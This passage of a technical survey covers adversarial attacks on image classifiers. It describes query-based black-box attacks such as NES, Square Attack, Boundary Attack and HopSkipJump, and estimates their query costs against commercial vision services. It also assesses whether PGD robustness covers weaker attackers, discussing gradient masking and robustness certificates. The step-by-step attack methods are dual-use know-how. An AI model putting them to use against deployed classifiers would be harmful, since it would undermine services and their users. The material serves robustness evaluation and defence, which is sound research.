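PGD in the ℓ∞ ball uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose every entry of the true gradient has the same size, ‖g‖₂/√d. The random error in each estimated entry is about ‖g‖₂/√q, so with q = 50 directions and d = 3,072 entries, the error is almost eight times the size of the true entry. The estimate still gets about 55% of the signs right. The other 45% of the gradient is on entries with the wrong sign, so by the formula for transfer attacks, the step achieves 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 10%, of the white-box gain.

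The attacker gets that 10% with 100 queries, while the full finite-difference gradient takes 6,144, so the rough estimate gains about six times as much per query. If the attacker draws new directions at every step, the errors tend to cancel over many steps while the correct part accumulates. When the gradient's entries differ in size, the estimate is also more likely to get the sign right on the largest ones, which matter most.

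Estimating the gradient exactly at 50 randomly chosen pixel values, as ZOO would, gives almost the same cosine, 0.13. But an ℓ∞ attacker who knows only 50 of the gradient's signs can usefully move only 50 pixel values, which achieves 1.6% of the white-box gain. Random directions do better here because they give a slightly informed guess about the sign at every pixel value.

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, each assigned a random target label, and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The attack produced the target label for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Each gradient estimate used a "population" of 50, which means 25 directions according to the paper's text and 50 according to its pseudocode. Each direction takes two queries, so the median attack took between 115 and 231 steps. At each step, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients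 was roughly 0.01.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" describes its NES attack as needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. The gap is probably large, but the paper does not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises the ℓ2 size of the change to the input, while the NES attack keeps the change within an ℓ∞ limit.

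### Saving queries with prior knowledge

Measuring the slope along q directions reveals only the part of the gradient that lies in the space those directions span. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, the squared cosine between that part and the whole gradient averages q/d, where d is the number of input values. No method of combining the measurements can do better on average. For 50 directions and 3,072 input values, the limit is a cosine of 0.128, and NES already reaches 0.127. *Prior Convictions* (2018) contains a related proof that a standard least-squares estimator is, in a certain sense, optimal for this problem.

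To save queries, the attacker has to know something about where the gradient is likely to point. *Prior Convictions* uses two kinds of prior knowledge, one of which is that the gradient changes little between steps of an attack. The attacker can therefore keep a running estimate and improve it instead of starting again at each step. If the attacker sampled 50 directions at each of ten steps and the gradient stayed the same throughout, the combined estimate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with the true gradient on CIFAR-10.

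The other kind of prior comes from the structure of images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can divide the image into tiles and estimate one value per tile. The paper reports that the two kinds of prior together improved on the best earlier attacks by a factor of two to six in success rate and query efficiency.

ZOO's small perturbations work for the same reason as the tiles. Suppose the attacker searches a space of only m dimensions that contains a fraction ρ of the gradient's length. The cosine with the full gradient is then about

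$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+m}}$$

For a 299 × 299 picture and m = 3,072, searching the smaller space beats searching the full space when ρ is above about 0.11. A randomly chosen space of that size would contain about 0.11 of the gradient's length, so it would save no queries. Enlarged 32 × 32 perturbations therefore help only to the extent that the target's gradient is smoother across the picture than random noise. Even then, some pictures, like the bagel, may have no adversarial example that the attacker can find in the smaller space.

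Optimisation theory also gives lower bounds on the number of queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) cites a result by Duchi and colleagues on the best possible rates for convex problems. In d dimensions, the worst-case error after T steps is proportional to √(d/T) for an algorithm that uses two function values per step, and to √(1/T) for one that uses stochastic gradients. Reaching the same error without gradients therefore takes about d times as many steps.

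These bounds give a defender little protection. They describe the hardest problem in a broad class of convex problems, and a network's loss isn't convex. They are also about how close the algorithm gets to the optimum, but an attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, which can happen very early on an undefended network.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. The search is guided by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier mislabels the input once the margin falls below zero.

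Earlier researchers had noticed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually move nearly every pixel value by the full +ε or −ε. Square Attack considers only perturbations of this kind, apart from values that would leave the valid pixel range. It works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of +ε or −ε in every colour channel.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position. For each colour channel, the attacker sets the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
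3. The attacker queries the target with the changed picture.
4. If the margin is lower than the best so far, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker restores the previous picture and tries another square.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size. In the ImageNet tests, they started at 5% of the image's area, or about 50 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image. The schedule halves this area eight times over 10,000 queries, so the last squares are about 3 pixels wide.

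The attack uses squares because the first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so each output depends on one window of pixels, say 3 × 3. A perturbation can change an output most when it covers the whole window. Suppose the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10. Thirty-six scattered pixels would usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most complete windows.

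This argument covers only the largest possible change in the first layer, so it gives an intuition about the whole network, not a proof. In tests on an ordinary ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, the attack needed an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 153 when it changed squares with independent signs. Giving every pixel in the square the same sign within each colour channel reduced the average to 73. Using rectangles with the same sign rule took 93 queries. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

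The attacker only compares margins, so a gradient that vanishes or points the wrong way at one point doesn't necessarily stop the search. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason. The search still needs scores that respond to changes in the input, because the attacker never accepts a square that leaves the margin unchanged.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a convergence guarantee, but only for a variant with independent signs, a smooth loss, and no limit on the size of the perturbation. Over T iterations, the smallest expected gradient length falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T. The search could still settle at a point where the loss is locally flat and the label is correct.

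### When the target returns only labels

Some services return a score for only the most likely class. If that class is the correct one, the attacker learns nothing directly about their target class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of the target class and gradually move it towards the original picture, using NES to keep the target class the most likely. This succeeded on 93.6% of pictures but took a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when the service returned every score.

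An adapted version of the NES attack works on classifiers that return labels but no scores. The attacker adds random noise to a picture many times and counts how often the classifier still returns the chosen label. A picture deep inside the chosen class keeps its label more often than one near the edge, so the attacker can use the count in place of a score. Each count took 50 queries, and NES needs many counts for each gradient estimate. In a test on 100 pictures, the attack had a 90% success rate and took a median of 2.7 million queries.

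The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, needs no substitute for a score. It also starts from a picture that the target already labels wrongly, however different it looks from the original, and then tries to bring it closer:

1. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws random noise until the target gives it a label other than the original picture's. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses a picture of the chosen class.
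2. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original picture, and checks the label.
3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves slightly towards the original picture and checks again.
4. The attacker keeps the new picture if its label is still wrong, or discards it and draws another random step.

Repeating this moves the picture along the decision boundary towards the original. The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways steps based on how often they succeed. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. A much lower share suggests that the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attacker shortens them. The attacker also shortens the inward steps when too few of them succeed, and ends the attack when their length approaches zero.

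On ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those from good white-box attacks, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations, and its changes were slightly smaller. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries made refinements that a person might not notice. In one targeted example, it took about 10,000 queries to turn a picture of a Dalmatian into one that people would clearly recognise as a cat, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

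### Estimating the boundary's direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards random steps that fail, even though each failure shows which side of the boundary that point is on. HopSkipJump uses the failures too. In each round, the attacker starts with a misclassified picture and searches the line between it and the original by binary search, repeatedly checking the midpoint and keeping the half where the label changes. At the precision Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend for ℓ2 attacks, the search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 26 for a 224 × 224 one.

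The attacker now has a picture xₜ very close to the boundary and needs the boundary's normal, which is the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. To estimate it, the attacker draws B random directions u_b of length 1, takes a small step δ along each, and records φ = +1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is right:

$$\hat n = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

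Directions that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others count negatively. When these signed directions are added, their components along the boundary tend to cancel, leaving a vector roughly normal to it. In practice, xₜ is slightly to one side of the boundary, so one label comes up more often than the other. Subtracting the average of φ from each value of φ reduces the resulting noise.

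To finish the round, the attacker moves xₜ along the estimated normal, halving the step until the new picture has a wrong label. The next binary search brings the picture back to the boundary, usually at a point closer to the original. The attacker uses 100 directions in the first round and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds on CIFAR-10.

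The labels are surprisingly informative at the boundary. If the boundary is flat and xₜ is exactly on it, the cosine between n̂ and the true normal is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64B}{0.64B+d}}$$

where 0.64 is 2/π. This is the NES formula with q replaced by 0.64B. Recording only the sign of each slope loses about a third of the information, but each direction takes one query instead of two. With 100 queries and 3,072 values, the cosine is 0.14, slightly higher than the 0.13 for NES. The difficulty with labels is that they give this information only at the boundary, and the attacker has to begin with a picture that may be far from the original.

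In tests on an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump found adversarial images much closer to the originals in ℓ2 distance than the Boundary Attack did with the same number of queries. After 1,000 queries, the median distance was 9.75 for HopSkipJump and 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. After 5,000, the medians were 2.30 and 31.95, and after 20,000 they were 0.84 and 2.71. A distance of 0.84 on a 224 × 224 image corresponds to a typical change of about half an intensity level out of 255.

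Targeted attacks were much harder. HopSkipJump's median distance for them after 20,000 queries was 10.95, about thirteen times the untargeted figure. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a poor starting image may leave the search at a point on the boundary that is only locally closest to the original. Their convergence theorem shows only that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the search approaches a stationary point, which need not be the closest point overall.

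### How many queries it takes

The figures below come from papers published between 2017 and 2020 and are mainly of historical interest. The targets were all undefended ImageNet networks. PGD-trained networks are considerably harder to fool with query attacks.

| Attack | Output used | Goal | Network | Queries per picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Untargeted, small ℓ2 change | Inception-v3 | Up to about 384,000 | 88.9% success |
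| NES | Scores | Targeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% success |
| Bandits (*Prior Convictions*) | Scores | Untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 957 (mean) | 96.6% success |
| SignHunter | Scores | Untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 471 (mean) | 99.0% success |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 197 (mean) | 99.7% success |
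| NES with noise counts | Label | Targeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted, smallest ℓ2 change | ResNet-50 | 1.2 million (mean) | Changes about as small as white-box attacks find |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Untargeted, smallest ℓ2 change | ResNet-50 | 20,000 (fixed) | Median ℓ2 distance 0.84 |

Only the rows for Bandits, SignHunter and Square Attack are directly comparable, because Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these attacks with the same network, perturbation limit and budget of 10,000 queries. SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient in blocks of pixels, starting with large blocks and dividing them into smaller ones. On VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so its initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

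A weaker attack can have a lower average query count, because researchers usually average only over the pictures on which the attack succeeded. In an ℓ2 test on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA, another score-based attack, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of pictures and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many difficult pictures that SimBA's left out. On the pictures where Square Attack, SimBA and a third attack, Bandits, all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

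AutoAttack currently allows 5,000 queries per image, which is half the limit in the 2020 comparison and a small fraction of what the early label-only attacks used. An attacker who makes more queries may therefore do better than AutoAttack's query component.

The difference between hundreds and millions of queries matters because commercial services charge for queries and limit their rate. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, their median attack would cost about $28 if the service returns scores and $6,500 if it returns only labels. At the 1,800 requests per minute that Google's vision service allowed in 2019, the label-only attack would take 25 hours.

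### Letting surrogates guide the queries

A surrogate's gradient is often the easiest prior knowledge to obtain. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient. Matching that with random directions would take several hundred queries on CIFAR-10, while computing the surrogate's gradient takes none. Adding slope measurements along 50 random directions would raise the cosine only to about 0.32. Queries are therefore more useful for testing whether a perturbation computed on the surrogate works on the target, and for choosing between several such perturbations.

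The Biased Boundary Attack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe, works on targets that return only labels. Like the original Boundary Attack, it proposes random steps near the decision boundary, but it mixes a surrogate model's gradient and smooth noise into each proposal. More proposals then succeed, so it needs far fewer queries than the original.

TREMBA (Transferable Embedding Based Black-box Attack) trains a generator on the surrogate before it sends any queries. The generator turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a full-size perturbation, and is trained to produce perturbations that fool the surrogate. To attack the target, the attacker uses NES to search over codes instead of pixels. The attacker has used the surrogate to choose this low-dimensional space, so ρ should be much larger than for a random space of the same size.

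BASES (Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search) reduces the search further, to K dimensions for K surrogates, however large the picture is. The attacker runs an ensemble attack on the surrogates, using a weighted sum of their losses instead of the plain mean, then submits the picture to the target and reads the score. The attacker then raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, makes a new picture, and keeps the new weight if the target's loss improves. BASES needs fewer queries to the target but more computation on the attacker's hardware, because each query requires a complete white-box attack on the surrogates.

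Using surrogate networks to reduce the number of queries is attractive when queries are expensive or closely watched. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that comparing attacks by query count ignores the computation needed to train the surrogates, which is substantial for ImageNet. An attacker who can download suitable networks avoids most of that computation, but someone attacking a specialised classifier may not find any.

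Hybrids also have the main weakness of transfer attacks. BASES can produce only perturbations from some weighting of its surrogates, and TREMBA only those its generator has learned to make. If the target relies on features that none of the surrogates use, both searches may fail even though adversarial examples exist. Square Attack and HopSkipJump need more queries, but they don't have this restriction.

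## The argument that PGD robustness covers weaker attackers

Mądry and colleagues expected both transfer attacks and query attacks to do badly against a PGD-trained classifier. Their argument has three steps:

1. PGD runs from different starting points end at local maxima with similar loss values.
2. Other attacks that rely only on gradients should therefore not find much higher losses than PGD does.
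3. Attackers with less access should do worse still, so robustness to PGD covers them too.

They tested the claim about loss values directly and offered the claim about gradient attacks as a conjecture. For attackers with less access, they gave only a few sentences of reasoning and some transfer experiments.

### Similar losses from different starting points

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of a PGD run depends on its starting point. On both a normally trained network and a PGD-trained one, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses on a given network fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained network.

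The runs' end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their perturbations were nearly perpendicular to each other. On the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate local maxima with similar loss values.

If none of 100,000 random starts leads to a much higher peak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points would lead to one. That is strong evidence about PGD with random starts, but much weaker evidence about the whole ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, a box 99% as wide as the ball in each of the 3,072 dimensions fills only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the ball's volume. Every run that starts in such a box could lead to a much higher peak, and 100,000 random starts would still almost certainly miss it.

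Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them, since many random restarts had found none. This is reasonable for an attacker who starts at random. But a transfer attacker starts from a perturbation that already fools a surrogate, and the experiment doesn't show that such a point leads to the same kind of maximum as a random start.

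Runs can also end at similar losses without reaching the highest loss nearby. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, using seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off each time, but Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD reached a higher loss. The runs in the 2017 experiment all used the same kind of fixed step, which may partly explain why their final losses were similar.

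*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyzes PGD theoretically on a two-layer network with random weights and an ℓ2 limit ε on the perturbation. With high probability, PGD with a small enough step size η gets close to a local maximum on the surface of the ball of allowed perturbations within a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The paper also shows that scaling down the inputs, with ε in proportion, makes the local maxima more concentrated, which may partly explain why they have similar losses.

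The theorem is weak support for a claim about trained deep networks because it applies only before training. It also requires a small ε and a network whose width grows as d^(5/2), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that is about 500 million hidden units, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't show that the local maximum is near the highest point in the ball.

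### From PGD to other gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD. One difficulty is that an attacker wants a wrong label, and a high loss is only a way to get one.

Two peaks of the cross-entropy loss can be equally high even though the classifier is wrong at only one of them. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If p is 0.4 at both peaks, the loss is 0.92 at both. At one peak, a single wrong class has a probability of 0.45, so the classifier gets the label wrong. At the other, nine wrong classes have about 0.07 each, so the label is right. An attack that maximizes a different function might reach the first peak more often, even if PGD has already found the highest cross-entropy it can.

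*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) shows that PGD's success can depend on where it starts, even against a linear classifier. The paper's example has one input value and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the correct class near the left end of the allowed range, while the other comes close at the right end but never overtakes it. PGD tries to raise the highest wrong score relative to the correct one. A run that starts in the left half succeeds, but one that starts in the right half climbs to the right end and fails. With two random starts, at least one therefore succeeds 75% of the time.

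Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class to raise that class's score relative to the correct one. In a linear model, these score differences have no local maximum below the global one, so the attack always finds an error if one exists. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs where an error existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found it 96.16% of the time.

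For deep networks, changing the loss often strengthens PGD more than improving its steps does. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 ℓ∞-trained models. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step PGD they tested left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and adaptive steps lowered this only to 54.00%. Adaptive PGD with a loss based on differences between class scores lowered it to 48.53%. All of these attacks are first-order, so PGD with cross-entropy was clearly not the strongest first-order attack on many of these models.

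The conjecture holds up better for the classifiers it was originally about. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.03%, about three percentage points below the originally reported figure and almost exactly the same as under AutoAttack. On the MNIST classifier, Gowal and colleagues lowered accuracy from the reported 89.62% to 88.21% using only ordinary PGD with better settings. These gaps are small, and the close agreement between MultiTargeted and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 suggests that further gradient attacks of this kind would reduce accuracy little further there.

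Mądry later co-wrote a more cautious account, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). It warns that no attack is universally the strongest, because every attack makes assumptions about the model. It also advises against testing a classifier only with the attack used to train it.

### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues compared their first-order attacker with the polynomially bounded adversary in cryptography. Cryptographers usually aim for security against every attacker whose computation grows only polynomially with the length of the key, rather than against attackers with unlimited computing time. In both cases, the defender chooses a broad class of attackers that includes methods nobody has invented yet.

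The two classes have different kinds of limits, which weakens the comparison. Every real attacker has limited computing time, but attackers don't have to use only gradients. An attacker with the weights can also compare loss values at distant points or search at random, as Square Attack does with a few thousand evaluations.

It is also unclear whether query attacks count as first-order attacks. In optimisation theory, a first-order method can usually use a function's value as well as its gradient. By that definition, a query attack is a first-order attack that ignores gradients, so the conjecture covers it. But the conjecture is then a much stronger claim, and runs of PGD alone give it little support. If first-order attacks can use only gradients, query attacks fall outside the class and need a separate argument.

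Cryptographers can also often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could solve some well-known problem, such as factoring large numbers, which mathematicians have long tried and failed to do efficiently. The conjecture about PGD has no such connection to a problem that people believe is hard. A classifier also has nothing like a key that the defender can lengthen to make attacks impractical. Carlini and colleagues point out that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

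Mądry and colleagues did not claim that the two notions were equivalent. They chose a definition based on optimisation because the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems was poorly understood and practitioners solve most of these problems with first-order methods. However, attackers can try methods that practitioners do not use to train networks.

### What a white-box attacker can simulate

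An attacker who has the weights can run any query attack on a private copy of the classifier, without paying for queries or risking a blocked account. They can also train a surrogate, attack it, and test the result on the copy. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues use this argument, as does *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

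This argument assumes that the white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has. An attacker who steals the weights but not the training data may be unable to train the surrogate that a black-box attacker would use. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the model may have to act quickly if the image is not known in advance, as Goodfellow (2018) notes in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library of attacks.

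The more serious problem is that PGD is only one white-box attack. A query attack cannot beat the best attack that uses the weights, but it can beat PGD. Uesato and colleagues introduced a quantity that makes this precise. The true adversarial risk R is the average loss under the worst allowed change, and the measured risk R̂ is the average loss under the change δ_A that a particular attack A finds:

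$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad \hat R(\theta,A)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta_A,y)\big]$$

The classifier's obscurity to A is the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,A)=R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta,A)\;\ge\;0$$

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R is the share of pictures that the classifier mislabels under some allowed change. Obscurity is the share that it mislabels under some allowed change but labels correctly under the change A finds.

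Now take any black-box attack B that stays within the same perturbation set. Subtracting the two measured risks cancels the true risk:

$$\hat R(\theta,B)-\hat R(\theta,\mathrm{PGD})=\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,\mathrm{PGD})-\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,B)\;\le\;\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,\mathrm{PGD})$$

A black-box attack can therefore beat PGD by at most the classifier's obscurity to PGD. If PGD leaves 47% accuracy and the obscurity is three percentage points, no black-box attack can reduce accuracy below 44%. The obscurity can be anything from zero to the full accuracy measured under PGD.

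Nobody can compute the obscurity of a large network exactly, because that would require the true risk. A stronger attack gives a lower bound, but only a certificate can give an upper bound. For example, AutoAttack shows that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has an obscurity of at least three percentage points to the PGD attack used to measure its originally reported accuracy.

### A staircase that stops PGD

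It is easy to construct a classifier with the greatest possible obscurity to PGD. Suppose the attacker can change a single input value by δ, and the margin between the correct class and the best wrong class is

$$M(\delta)=1-2\delta\ \text{ rounded to the nearest } 0.1,\qquad -1\le\delta\le 1$$

The classifier makes an error when M is below zero, which happens for every δ above 0.525. M is a step function of δ, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. PGD started at δ = 0 computes a gradient of zero, so it never moves and the label stays correct.

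A query attacker can compare the margins at two points farther apart. With a step of 0.2 in each direction, the central difference at δ = 0 is

$$\frac{M(0.2)-M(-0.2)}{0.4}=\frac{0.6-1.4}{0.4}=-2$$

This is the slope of the line before rounding. The attacker raises δ by 0.1, measures again and gets the same result. After six such moves and twelve queries, δ is 0.6 and the margin is −0.2, so the classifier makes an error. A central difference with a step below 0.025 would compare two points on the same flat tread and give zero, so ZOO's step of 0.0001 would fail here just as PGD does.

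Random restarts would let PGD succeed in this one-dimensional case, since 23.75% of starting points are already misclassified. They would not help with a full image. Suppose M depends in the same way on the average of the changes to 3,072 pixel values, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At a random starting point, this average is typically about 0.01 away from zero, far short of the 0.525 needed, so PGD would practically never succeed, even though setting every change to 1 gives a margin of −1. Square Attack could still make progress, because switching 5% of the changes from −1 to 1 lowers the margin by 0.2.

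PGD runs on this larger classifier would also end at very similar losses. About 98% of random starting points have a margin of exactly 1.0, nearly all the others have 0.9 or 1.1, and PGD leaves each one where it began. So the final losses can fall in a narrow range even when an attacker can always fool the classifier. The 2017 experiments rule out this extreme case for the networks that Mądry and colleagues tested, because the loss rose during their runs and ended well above its value at random points. On a staircase, the loss would not have changed.

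An attacker with the weights can get past the staircase even more easily. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong because of operations such as rounding. It proposes computing the classifier's output as usual but calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Here that gives a slope of exactly −2 without any queries. The staircase therefore shows that a black-box attack can be stronger than PGD, but the best white-box attack is still at least as strong as any black-box attack. Several published defences have masked their gradients in similar ways.

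### When exact gradients are enough

The query attack beats PGD on the staircase because the margin jumps. If M changes continuously, as it does in an ordinary network, the fundamental theorem of calculus relates the central difference to the exact slope M′:

$$\frac{M(\delta+h)-M(\delta-h)}{2h}=\frac{1}{2h}\int_{-h}^{h}M'(\delta+s)\,ds$$

The query attacker measures the left side, and the right side is the average of the exact slope over the same interval. An attacker with the weights can estimate that average by computing the gradient at several nearby points. The equation fails on the staircase because the central difference is −2 but the slope is zero wherever it exists.

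The same equation holds along any direction in image space. Exact gradients therefore provide any information a query attacker could get from a central difference. The central difference also usually takes more computation, because it measures one direction at a time, while a single gradient calculation covers them all.

This does not quite save PGD, which uses the slope at a single point and not an average. Suppose the margin is

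$$M(\delta)=1-2\delta+0.1\sin(100\,\delta)$$

This function has no jumps, but it has small, steep waves. At δ = 0 the slope is +8, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves left to lower the margin. With very small steps, the attack stops at about δ = −0.014, where the margin is 0.93. A central difference with a step of 0.2 estimates the slope as −1.54, so an attacker who uses it moves right, which is the correct direction. Averaging the exact slope between −0.2 and 0.2 also gives −1.54, but standard PGD doesn't do this.

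So exact gradients are enough only if the slope changes little over the distance across which the query attack measures it. In that case, the central difference nearly equals the slope at the centre, and estimates from random directions only add noise. This noise may occasionally lead the search to a better peak, but it gives the query attacker no systematic advantage. Carlini and colleagues say that there should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds but a gradient attack fails. If the gradient-free attack does better overall, they consider that strong evidence of gradient masking.

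Uesato and colleagues checked whether a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier had learned to mask its gradients with small, steep waves in its loss surface, though they did not expect it to have done so. They ran PGD and SPSA, which estimates gradients from finite differences, on 1,000 test images with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 intensity levels. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of the images, or about two. The two attacks also reached similar margins on most images.

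One would expect this if the loss is smooth enough for PGD to follow. Uesato and colleagues call the result far from conclusive. Both attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples, which could easily happen because both follow a local slope.

### Combining attacks picture by picture

Overall accuracy can hide cases in which a weaker attack succeeds and a stronger one fails. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly before any attack. PGD breaks 40 of them, and a query attack breaks 15, including three that PGD missed. Accuracy is 60% under PGD and 85% under the query attack, but these figures don't show the three extra pictures. The two attacks together break 43 pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 57%, and PGD alone overestimates it by at least three percentage points.

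In general, let c_A(i) be 1 if the classifier still labels picture i correctly under attack A, and 0 otherwise. For N pictures,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_A c_A(i)\;\le\;\min_A\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_A(i)$$

In the middle expression, a picture counts as robust only if it survives every attack. The expression on the right is the accuracy under the single best attack, which can be far too high. Goodfellow, who calls the combination of attacks "attack bundling", gives an extreme case with n pictures and n attacks, each of which breaks a different picture. The error rate under any one attack is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but the combined error rate is 100%.

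In Croce and Hein's tests of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, the four attacks in AutoAttack together broke only 24 more of the 10,000 test pictures than the best single attack. Square Attack, which left 53.10% accuracy on its own, therefore broke at most 24 pictures that the three gradient attacks missed. The gap was larger on another CIFAR-10 classifier, where the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy and the combination left 29.35%.

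Whether a real attacker can combine attacks like this depends on their access to the model. An attacker with the weights can try every candidate on a private copy and submit only one that works. A query attacker has to test candidates on the service itself, using one query for each. A transfer attacker who can't query the target has to choose a candidate without seeing the target's output on any of them. Goodfellow suggests picking the one that fools the most surrogates.

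## Proofs of robustness and what they cover

Certificates cover black-box attackers without any argument about surrogates, queries or what an attacker with the weights could simulate.

### Why a certificate covers every attacker

Let m(x) be the margin at picture x, which is above zero when the label is right. To certify x, a program computes a number B that satisfies

$$B\;\le\;\min_{\delta\in S} m(x+\delta)$$

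If B is above zero, the classifier gives the right label under every change in the perturbation set S. This includes any change in S that an attacker makes using a surrogate or finds after a million queries.

Certificates therefore give an upper bound on a classifier's obscurity to PGD, which is the most by which a black-box attack could lower its accuracy below its accuracy under PGD. If the classifier has accuracy P under PGD, and a program certifies that it labels a share C of the test pictures correctly throughout S, its obscurity is at most P − C.

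In a deployed system nobody knows the correct label, so the program uses the predicted class instead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate then shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only pictures whose prediction is both certified and correct.

### Exact verification and how much PGD misses

An exact verifier determines whether the minimum margin is really above zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for networks that are linear except for their ReLUs, units that output y = max(z, 0) for an input z. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the following constraints describe the unit exactly:

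$$y\ge z,\quad y\ge 0,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le z-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

When a is 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0. When a is 1, the first and fourth force y to equal z. Everything else in the problem is linear, including the ℓ∞ ball, which limits each pixel value to a range. The verifier uses a standard solver to search for a point in the ball where a wrong class outscores the correct one. Given enough time, the solver either returns such a point, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

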